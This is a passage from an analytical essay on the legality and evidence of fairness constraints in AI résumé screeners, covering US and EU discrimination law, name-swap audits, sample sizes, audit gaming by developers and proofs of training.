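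Ho and Xiang doubt that a program could be defended on the grounds that race is only one of thousands of inputs, or that it uses race only during training. Michigan also considered grades, essays and much else. A method that ignores race after training can still treat people differently by race in practice, while giving up information that would help some of them. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that hires based on how many computer science electives applicants took. If minority students avoided those courses because they felt unwelcome, the number is a poor measure of their ability. A model that knows each applicant's group can give the number less weight for those students and become both fairer and more accurate, but it has to treat identical transcripts differently.

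Ho and Xiang argue that government contracting cases offer a legal basis for correcting a disparity. These cases allow a public body to use numerical racial remedies for its own past discrimination if it has strong evidence of that discrimination and the remedy is proportionate. For example, if a city could show that its recruiters' past bias accounts for four points of a nine-point gap in supervisor hiring, it could try to close those four points but not the other five. *Students for Fair Admissions* left room for remedies of this kind. However, the city would have to document its own discrimination, and people suing over that discrimination could use the record as evidence.

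Jason Bent, whose article Ho and Xiang cite, looks mainly at Title VII and concludes that the most plausible justification for correcting a disparity is a voluntary affirmative-action plan. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. The plan was temporary, addressed an obvious imbalance in jobs that had long been segregated, and did not unnecessarily harm white workers. *Weber* is still binding, and an employer with hardly any female supervisors might qualify under it. However, the 1991 ban on adjusting scores has no exception for such plans, and the current justices seem unlikely to extend *Weber*.

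Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), thinks designers overestimate the legal barrier to using race. In Hellman's view, the law does not forbid every use of race, and may permit using it to determine which other traits predict well for which racial groups. That would help the technology company in Ho and Xiang's example. The argument is harder to make in hiring, where Title VII bans different cutoffs for different racial groups whether or not they improve accuracy.

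Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues that a court should ask whether the designer discriminated against anyone before asking whether affirmative action is justified. Building a model involves many choices, and no version is a neutral baseline that white applicants are entitled to. An employer that finds and fixes its model's bias against Black applicants has not necessarily classified any individual by race.

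Banks and colleagues would like the law to allow such repairs but are less confident that it will. They imagine an employer that finds its screener selects white applicants at a much higher rate, then either retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that a court following the reasoning of *Ricci* could treat either response as discrimination. They also mention a narrower reading of the case, which is the employer's best reply.

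On that reading, New Haven's mistake was to change the rules after people had relied on them. Many candidates had studied for months, and one, who was dyslexic, had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape. The U.S. Supreme Court majority stressed these expectations. It also wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. An employer that tunes its screener before applications open upsets no such expectations, but one that finds a disparity, retrains the model and rescreens the same applicants looks much more like New Haven.

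In his concurrence, Scalia objects that an employer that avoids a hiring quota but designs its practices to reach the same numbers still discriminates, just "one step up the chain". The majority's passage is binding, and Kim's argument fits it well, but "fair opportunity" is not the same as a limit of three points. An employer that removes an irrelevant criterion can comfortably rely on the passage, while one that trains a model until the numbers match is closer to what Scalia described.

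In 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which was allegedly adopted to change the school's racial make-up. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that such a policy can be intentional discrimination. The Court may eventually have to decide that question.

### What a network learns when trained for parity

Kim's position is strongest if the constrained model really does treat applicants alike. But the mathematics of a group constraint pushes the other way. The screener never receives an applicant's group, so it responds to the average reward adjustment among applicants whose résumés look the same. For résumé $x$, that average is

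$$0.6\,P(B \mid x) - 0.48\,P(A \mid x).$$

Recommending an applicant brings a bonus of 0.49 if the résumé indicates a 90% probability that they belong to group B, and a penalty of 0.37 if it indicates a 90% probability that they belong to group A. When résumés reveal nothing about group, recommending any applicant brings the same bonus of 0.06. The constraint therefore rewards the model for inferring applicants' groups.

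*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks do this, using celebrity photographs labelled with traits such as smiling, attractive, young and male. In each experiment, a network predicted one trait, and a penalty in its training loss discouraged unequal selection rates across a second, protected trait. The paper repeated each experiment at twelve penalty strengths and measured how well a simple classifier could recover the protected trait from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of 72 experiments, a stronger penalty tended to make the trait easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In the networks that predicted attractiveness, the classifier could identify a person's sex with up to 98% accuracy.

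Information inside a network need not affect its decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues also built a version that uses sex openly. It adds an ordinary score $f(x)$ to a guess at the person's sex $g(x)$:

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2.$$

With suitable values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, this model matched the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random seed did. The researchers then replaced each person's $g(x)$ with a typical value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of the decisions in the copy of the most strongly penalised network, whereas retraining with a new seed changed about 7%.

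This also applies beyond photographs. Earlier work by Zachary Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to meet a limit on the gap in selection rates is to use a different cutoff for each group. A network trained to be accurate within such a limit will move towards using separate cutoffs if it can tell the groups apart.

Lohaus and colleagues conclude that these networks engage in disparate treatment and many uses of them would probably be unlawful in the United States. This conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. The 30% figure describes an imitation of the network, and they acknowledge that they can't identify any individual who lost out because of their sex. When the penalty made only a small correction, as with smiling, they couldn't tell whether disparate treatment had occurred. They also don't expect the result to hold for methods that remove group information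 from the network. Sex is easier to see in a face than in a résumé, although language models can pick up race from as little as a college affiliation.

For a résumé screener, it matters which signals the model uses to make the adjustment. If women have more employment gaps, the bonus could teach the model to stop penalizing gaps, which would also help men with gaps. Or it could teach the model to favour women's names. The employer can check by swapping the names on résumés and running the constrained model again. If the model now ranks "Michelle" above "Michael" on identical résumés, a rejected man can use that result as evidence of discrimination.

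### Designs by legal risk

Courts have said very little about these techniques, so any ranking is a prediction. For race and sex in American hiring, it would probably look like this:

| Design | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|
| The policy receives the applicant's group or uses separate cutoffs | Very high |
| Group labels appear only in the training loss | High if name swaps change the output, moderate otherwise |
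| The employer rebalances the training data | Moderate to low, depending on how |
| The employer chooses among finished models | Fairly low if they are equally useful |
| Training requires the same output when a name is swapped | Very low |

GLHF gives different groups different answers, so it belongs in the first row. A lender that used it to vary loan advice by race would also risk violating credit law. FARO belongs in the second row, where a fixed numerical target raises the risk.

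Lohaus and colleagues also tested a form of rebalancing called "massaging", which relabels the strongest rejected members of one group as successes and the weakest successful members of the other as failures. Networks trained on these labels behaved much like the penalised networks, and up to 35% of decisions changed in the same test. Adding more résumés from women is a milder form, but the employer still does it because of sex. The safest form is to have recruiters review old decisions with the names hidden and correct mistakes in either direction.

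Choosing among finished models is easier to defend because each applicant faces the same model. In the earlier discussion of alternatives, models X and Y were both 90% accurate, but X had a ten-point gap and Y had a two-point gap. If the first random seed had happened to produce Y, nobody would have called it a preference for group B. Title VII also makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, so it would be odd if adopting one were always illegal. The argument is weaker if Y is noticeably less accurate, or if the employer switches models after seeing this year's applicants.

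The conflict is much smaller for age and disability. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, and the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people sue for discrimination because they lack a disability. An employer could therefore set a minimum selection rate for applicants with disabilities with little risk that other applicants would sue. State laws may be stricter, especially on age.

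### Equal treatment with unequal results

A constraint that forbids the output to change when a name is swapped is safe because it enforces the ban on disparate treatment directly. As with the summaries that mentioned every employment gap, though, it can leave a disparate impact in place. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the warehouse, and 20% of the men and 56% of the women have employment gaps. The table compares three models:

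| | Ignores names | Favours women's names | Ignores names and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with unbroken careers recommended | 35% | 35% | 25.5% |
| Women with unbroken careers recommended | 35% | 50% | 25.5% |
| Men with gaps recommended | 10% | 10% | 25.5% |
| Women with gaps recommended | 10% | 14% | 25.5% |
| **All men recommended** | 30% | 30% | 25.5% |
| **All women recommended** | 21% | 30% | 25.5% |

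The first model passes every name swap, but its adverse-impact ratio is 0.70. The second has a ratio of 1 but fails the name swap, because a woman with an unbroken career has a 50% chance of an interview and an otherwise identical man has a 35% chance. The third passes both tests and produces the same number of interviews as the first.

An employer could aim for the third model by training with both a limit on the disparity and a ban on changes in the model's output after a name swap. The correction would then have to come from how the model weighs the rest of the résumé. This does not guarantee equal treatment, because the model could still use a women's college or a sports team as a signal of gender. It may also reduce accuracy if employment gaps do predict performance, and in that case the employer may be able to defend the first model as a business necessity.

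Name-swap constraints can widen a disparity. In several of the audits described earlier, language models slightly favoured applicants with Black or female names. Removing that preference would lower those groups' selection rates. If the preference had been offsetting another criterion that disadvantaged those groups, the employer would then have a disparate-impact problem it had not seen before.

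### Selling to the federal government

Developers also face pressure from a large customer, the US federal government. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful in response to factual questions and ideologically neutral. The order defines neutrality partly as not manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings.

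In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

The order does not apply to the warehouse or amend Title VII. But developers often sell versions of one base model to everyone, so they have a reason to keep anything that resembles demographic balancing out of that model. The order's description of DEI includes manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in outputs, which could cover a group constraint on stories or images. The description also includes discrimination by race or sex, so a name-swap constraint seems easily compatible with the order. A developer can reduce the risk further by disclosing what it did, since the order is aimed mainly at judgments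 that users cannot see. Developers will probably leave group constraints to the companies that tune models for particular decisions.

### Positive action in Europe

Lohaus and colleagues observe that European law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination. Replacing an unjustified criterion with a fairer one is generally just complying with the law. Favouring members of a disadvantaged group goes further and is called positive action. The EU's equality directives let member states allow it, so what a private employer may do depends on national law.

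The EU's Court of Justice set limits on preferring women for public-sector jobs in a series of cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider reasons specific to an individual man for choosing him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified women.

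The most useful case for a résumé screener is *Badeck* (2000), in which the court accepted a German rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. The court allowed more at that stage because an interview is only a chance to compete for a job. A Rotterdam warehouse that limited the gap in interview recommendations would therefore have a stronger legal case than one that limited the gap in job offers. It would still have to check that the women it added met the job's requirements. A fixed bonus in training also operates automatically, which was the problem in *Kalanke*, so the manager who can overrule the model would need to seriously consider the men it rejected.

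British law lets employers prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group in recruitment only if the candidates are equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated all 127 applicants who passed its selection process as equally qualified and then favoured those from underrepresented groups. The tribunal did not believe that so many applicants were equally qualified. An employer whose model gives 250 applicants a score of 4 would have the same difficulty if it used sex to choose among them.

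## What regulators and courts need as evidence

An employer that tunes its screener under a group constraint may later want credit for it in a lawsuit, an investigation or a contract dispute. Somebody who did not build the model then has to check the employer's account. Training settings and a log can show that the constraint was in place, but only a test on new applicants can show that the model met it. To show that the constraint mattered, the employer needs a comparison model tuned on the same data without it. (The log gives a clue here too, because the Lagrangian multiplier falls to zero if the model would have met the limit anyway.)

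### Evidence at each stage of a case

A court hearing a disparate-impact claim would start with the hiring results, and the constraint would come up later, if at all.

| What a party must prove | Main evidence | Who must produce it | What a training log adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disparity | Selection rates of real applicants | Plaintiff, usually from the employer's records | Rates on the training résumés only |
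| Business necessity | A study linking the model's scores to job performance | Employer | What the model learned to imitate |
| A less discriminatory alternative | A practice that works as well with a smaller gap | Plaintiff | The models the employer trained and rejected |

To prove a disparity, the plaintiff first has to choose a comparison group. Watkins and colleagues note that an analyst could compare Brooklyn's firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The choice is easier with a screener because its applicants are on file, though the parties could still argue about whether to count people who lacked a required licence.

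They could also argue about which step to measure. Under the EEOC guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over a single step of a hiring process if the whole process has no adverse impact. That policy does not bind private plaintiffs. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final result was no defence to a claim about the test. The warehouse employer therefore needs selection rates for the model's recommendations as well as for interviews and job offers.

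An employer that claims business necessity must prove that its model is related to the job. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, recalls an example in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). In 2021, the agency settled a case against a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to driving a truck, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

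The guidelines let an employer validate a test by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it samples the work itself (as a typing test does for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job needs. A résumé doesn't sample a warehouse supervisor's work, so the employer would probably have to show that the model's scores predict performance. If the correlation between scores and first-year ratings is 0.2, a study needs about 194 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An employer that hires 60 supervisors a year would need more than three years to hire that many, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark also may not justify ranking applicants by score.

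At trial the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the guidelines tell the employer to look for one as part of its validation study. EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016) requires the report to describe the scope, method and findings of that search. A training log already contains much of this information, so it is useful to both sides. If the warehouse employer trained a model with 81% accuracy and a three-point gap but deployed one with 82% accuracy and a nine-point gap, the plaintiff could use the log to propose the first model as the less discriminatory alternative.

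### How many applicants a test needs

Suppose the model recommends 30% of group A and 24% of group B, an adverse-impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The number of applicants a test needs in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[q_A(1-q_A)+q_B(1-q_B)\big]}{(q_A-q_B)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3924}{0.0036} \approx 855.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to significance at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 applicants per group, the test would miss this disparity almost three times in four.

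The test needs more applicants when the employer is more selective or one group is small, and both are common in hiring. If the model recommends only 5% of one group and 4% of the other, the test needs about 6,700 applicants per group. At the original recommendation rates, it needs about 4,500 applicants in total, instead of 1,700, if group B makes up only a tenth of the pool.

These figures are for detecting a disparity. An employer that wants to prove its ratio is above 0.8 needs a different test, because finding no significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small. If the true ratio is 0.9, the employer needs about 2,300 applicants per group for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.8, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true ratio is 1, about 590 per group are enough. Certifying a model that only just complies therefore takes many more applicants, which is another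 reason to train with a stricter limit than the one the employer promises.

### Records the law already requires

The employee-selection guidelines ask employers with more than 100 workers to check each job for adverse impact at least once a year. The check covers every racial, ethnic and sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer must also record which steps cause it, and must keep collecting those figures for at least two years after the adverse impact ends. If an employer has not kept this data and a group is under-represented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

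The burden is modest, averaging about 17 hours a year per employer, based on figures that DirectEmployers takes from the EEOC's renewal request. The guidelines limit employers' use of group labels to appropriate purposes such as measuring adverse impact, and DirectEmployers advises keeping the labels apart from applications and out of hiring decisions. Testing a finished screener with the labels clearly fits these limits. Including them in the training loss is harder to reconcile with DirectEmployers' advice, so an employer that plans to do so should at least tell applicants when it asks for the information.

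The EEOC wants to rescind all of this through two separate processes. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the record-keeping rules need a separate proposal and a public comment period, while the advice on validation is closer to withdrawal. In its view, withdrawing the advice would leave the business-necessity defence intact but remove the accepted method of proving it, though courts may keep using that method anyway. Federal hiring suggests the same, since NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures.

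New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. It does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so an audit covers only the first row of the table above. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tool, and an employer whose managers can overrule the model might conclude that it does not.

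Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency.

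California requires more record-keeping than the city. Its October 2025 regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. That seems to cover the warehouse's fine-tuning examples. Under the regulations, the quality, recency and scope of any anti-bias testing are relevant in a discrimination dispute, as are the results and the employer's response to them. A two-year-old test that found a gap nobody addressed could therefore hurt the employer's case more than help it.

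The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they will not apply to hiring systems until December 2027. The provider must write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market and keep that documentation for ten years. The documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise and which trade-offs the provider made, so a group constraint belongs in it. It must also describe how the provider measured potentially discriminatory impacts and include dated, signed test reports. For hiring systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, and an authority might not look at the documentation until something goes wrong.

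### What Massachusetts required of a lender

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models to decide on applications. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions, a criticism that could apply to a screener that imitates recruiters.

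Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Earnest agreed to pay the money, adopt written policies for its models, set up a team to oversee them, test them regularly for unfair lending, keep records of the models and the results, and report to the attorney general. The state wanted a process for finding disparities and someone responsible for responding to them, but the announced terms did not include a maximum gap between groups or a constraint in training. An employer under similar terms would have to test its model for disparities, but could comply whether or not it had constrained the model in training.

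### Name swaps and individual decisions

Testers like name swaps because the method needs little data. Suppose changing a man's name to a woman's switches a model's decision from recommend to reject for 8% of résumés and from reject to recommend for 2%. The net effect is six percentage points, as in the earlier calculation, but about 220 résumés are enough to detect it because each is compared with a copy that differs only in the name.

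If two applications differ only in a protected trait and get different results, that difference is evidence of disparate treatment. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, settled in 2023, an applicant had sent the company two applications that were identical except for the date of birth, and got an interview only with the more recent date. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A paired comparison like this shows the reason for a rejection more directly than a table of selection rates can.

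A name test cannot establish an adverse-impact ratio, because it compares applicants with the same qualifications and careers who differ only in name. Morla and colleagues also found that the names in their benchmark suggested social class as well as race, so a model's response to them reflects both. Selection rates for real applicants measure the whole disparity but do not explain it.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to connect the two by auditing one decision at a time. An auditor marks some features as proxies for protected characteristics. The program resets them to the values of the advantaged group, scores the person again and flags the case if the decision changes. On census data, with a high income standing in for being hired, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people the proxies had harmed, compared with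 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because Barach defines "harmed" by the same recalculation that ranks the cases. Resetting people to the advantaged group's values should barely change that group's own scores, yet Barach reports an average shift of 7.5 points for it, which looks more like a comparison with an average applicant. Correcting the flagged decisions also left a disparity, because supposedly neutral features such as education were still correlated with group membership. A résumé has no single field to reset, so the auditor would have to rewrite the text. The method is most promising after somebody has proved a disparity, when an employer needs to know which rejected applicants to reconsider first.

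### Choosing a test the model will pass

Zollo and colleagues warn of "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking), in which a developer searches for a test that makes a model look fair. This can happen without intent to deceive. For example, an engineer might get a bad result, decide the sample was odd and try another.

A developer can get a passing result for a failing model by repeating the test. The warehouse model recommends 30% of group A and 22% of group B, so its true ratio is 0.73. On a random sample of 200 applicants per group, its measured ratio will reach the passing mark of 0.8 about three times in ten, and a developer that runs ten such tests has a 97% chance of at least one pass. With 2,000 applicants per group, the model passes a single test only about one time in twenty. The developer can also try different prompts, cutoffs and temperatures, which change the true ratio as well as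 the measured one.

A fixed protocol removes most of the developer's freedom over how to test and what to report. Before testing, the developer writes down the applicants, prompt, settings, cutoff, measure and sample size, and commits to reporting every run. Zollo and colleagues argue that vague regulations leave these choices to the developer, so a company can comply with an uninformative test. New York City requires publication of only the most recent audit, so an employer could in principle keep commissioning audits until one produced a favorable result.

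Hidden tests also help. Morla and colleagues keep part of their benchmark secret and publish a commitment to it, a kind of digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. They also plant a "canary", a marker that can reveal whether a model has trained on the test. A hidden test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps receiving scores and adjusting the model to them. An employer has a better source of unseen test cases in each month's new applicants.

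The usefulness of an independent audit depends on how much control the auditor has over the test. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial interest in the tool or its vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the sample from the complete applicant records and run the model with the version and settings that recruiters use.

### Access to the model and proof of training

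A plaintiff can demand relevant records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Trade secrets have no absolute protection in federal court, so a judge can order disclosure and restrict it to lawyers and experts. A judge could also refuse, as in a hypothetical case from Cen and colleagues in which the plaintiff requests the training data and then the model, and the judge denies both requests because he accepts that they are trade secrets. Access is harder to get when the model belongs to a vendor that is not a party to the case.

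A neutral expert could run both sides' tests on the vendor's computers, so that the model never leaves them. This works only if the vendor still has the version used for the disputed decisions. If the vendor overwrote the March model in June, nobody can rerun decisions from March.

Verifying the training itself is harder. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed one approach in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and for each pass through the data an auditor reruns the stretches of training that changed the model most. An auditor could also choose stretches at random. If the developer had falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But different chips produce slightly different numbers, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches. Later research showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance.

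A zero-knowledge proof avoids the rerun by letting a developer prove that it carried out a stated calculation on data it has committed to, without revealing the data or the model. Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues did this in 2023 for decision trees trained under a fairness condition, which is close to what a regulator would want. Neural networks require far more computation. In 2024 Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days, and an 8-billion-parameter language model is 800 times larger. Proving a property of a finished model is faster. *FairZK* (2025) produced a fairness proof for a network with 47 million parameters in under six minutes.

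These costs will fall, but even a perfect proof would establish only that the program applied a three-point limit to a particular file of résumés. A court would also want to know whether the group labels were right, whether the résumés resembled this year's applicants and whether managers followed the recommendations, and the proof could not establish any of this. Proof of training would be most useful in a contract dispute where a vendor had promised to train under a constraint.

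### Records as evidence of intent

A complete log could also help a man the screener rejected. It would record the bonus for recommending women and the deduction for recommending men, and his lawyer would show both to the court.

The EEOC raises a broader version of this worry when it argues that collecting workforce data may encourage employers to discriminate. The law firm Littler reports that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, also thinks balanced figures may lead employers to assume wrongly that they are complying. Commissioner Kotagal replied, according to the law firm Seyfarth, that disparate-impact analyses, validation studies and investigations all depend on such data. Lucas is right that employers with records can be tempted to aim for particular numbers. But without records an employer cannot discover that its screener penalises something irrelevant to the job, and it would struggle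 to show the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires before a race- or sex-based correction.

Ogletree Deakins recommends having lawyers direct the analysis so that attorney-client privilege protects it, as it protected Workday's bias tests. But an employer generally cannot rely on a favourable test in court while withholding the unfavourable ones, so it may have to waive the privilege to benefit from California's rule on testing. The privilege does not cover underlying facts, such as how many women applied. Destroying records is worse, because a court may penalise an employer for discarding evidence it had a duty to keep.

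Safe harbours would reduce the conflict, and some already exist. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation. For decades this protection covered voluntary affirmative-action plans that followed the agency's 1979 guidelines. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines in July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use them as a defence. Texas's AI statute gives a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

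Credit law offers a more useful model. A lender's voluntary self-test is privileged if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to pose as borrowers, and not analyses of existing loan files. A lender that tested its chatbot by swapping names in the prompts could probably keep the results private. It could not keep selection rates calculated for its real applicants private, even though those rates are better evidence of disparate impact.

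Congress could extend this privilege to employment and include tests on real applicants. The strongest objection is d-hacking, since an employer could run a weak test and claim protection. To limit this, the law could require employers to fix the test protocol in advance and could protect only their analysis, leaving selection rates open to discovery. The privilege should not excuse the disparity, or a rejected applicant would lose a valid claim because the employer had measured the harm.

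### An evidence file for the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse employer deploys its constrained screener in March and tests it on 2,300 men and 2,300 women who apply afterwards. A useful file at the end of the year might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Digital fingerprints of the weights, prompt, temperature and cutoff; a working copy kept for four years |
| Training | Sources of the résumés and labels; three-point limit; multiplier and measured rates after each update |
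| Comparison model | Same data, no limit: 30% of men and 21% of women recommended |
| New applicants | 30% of men and 27% of women recommended; ratio 0.90 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.99) |
| Interviews | 29% of men and 25% of women; ratio 0.86; record of managers' overrides |
| Name test | 220 résumés under men's and women's names; every changed decision listed |
| Alternatives | Accuracy and gap of every model trained, with the reason for rejecting it |
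| Job performance | Study planned; no results yet |
| Responsibility | Test protocol dated before the test; names of the people who approved the model and reviewed the results |

The employer would need similar figures for race, and it should keep applicants' identities out of the copy it shows to outsiders. The new applicants provide good evidence that the ratio for recommendations is above 0.8, but the employer should not claim they prove that the model meets its three-point limit, because the measured gap of three points has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.6.

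The most serious weakness is the blank entry for job performance. Nobody hired through the screener has worked as a supervisor for a full year. The employer may be tempted to report how often the model agrees with the company's recruiters instead, but those recruiters may be the source of the disparity.
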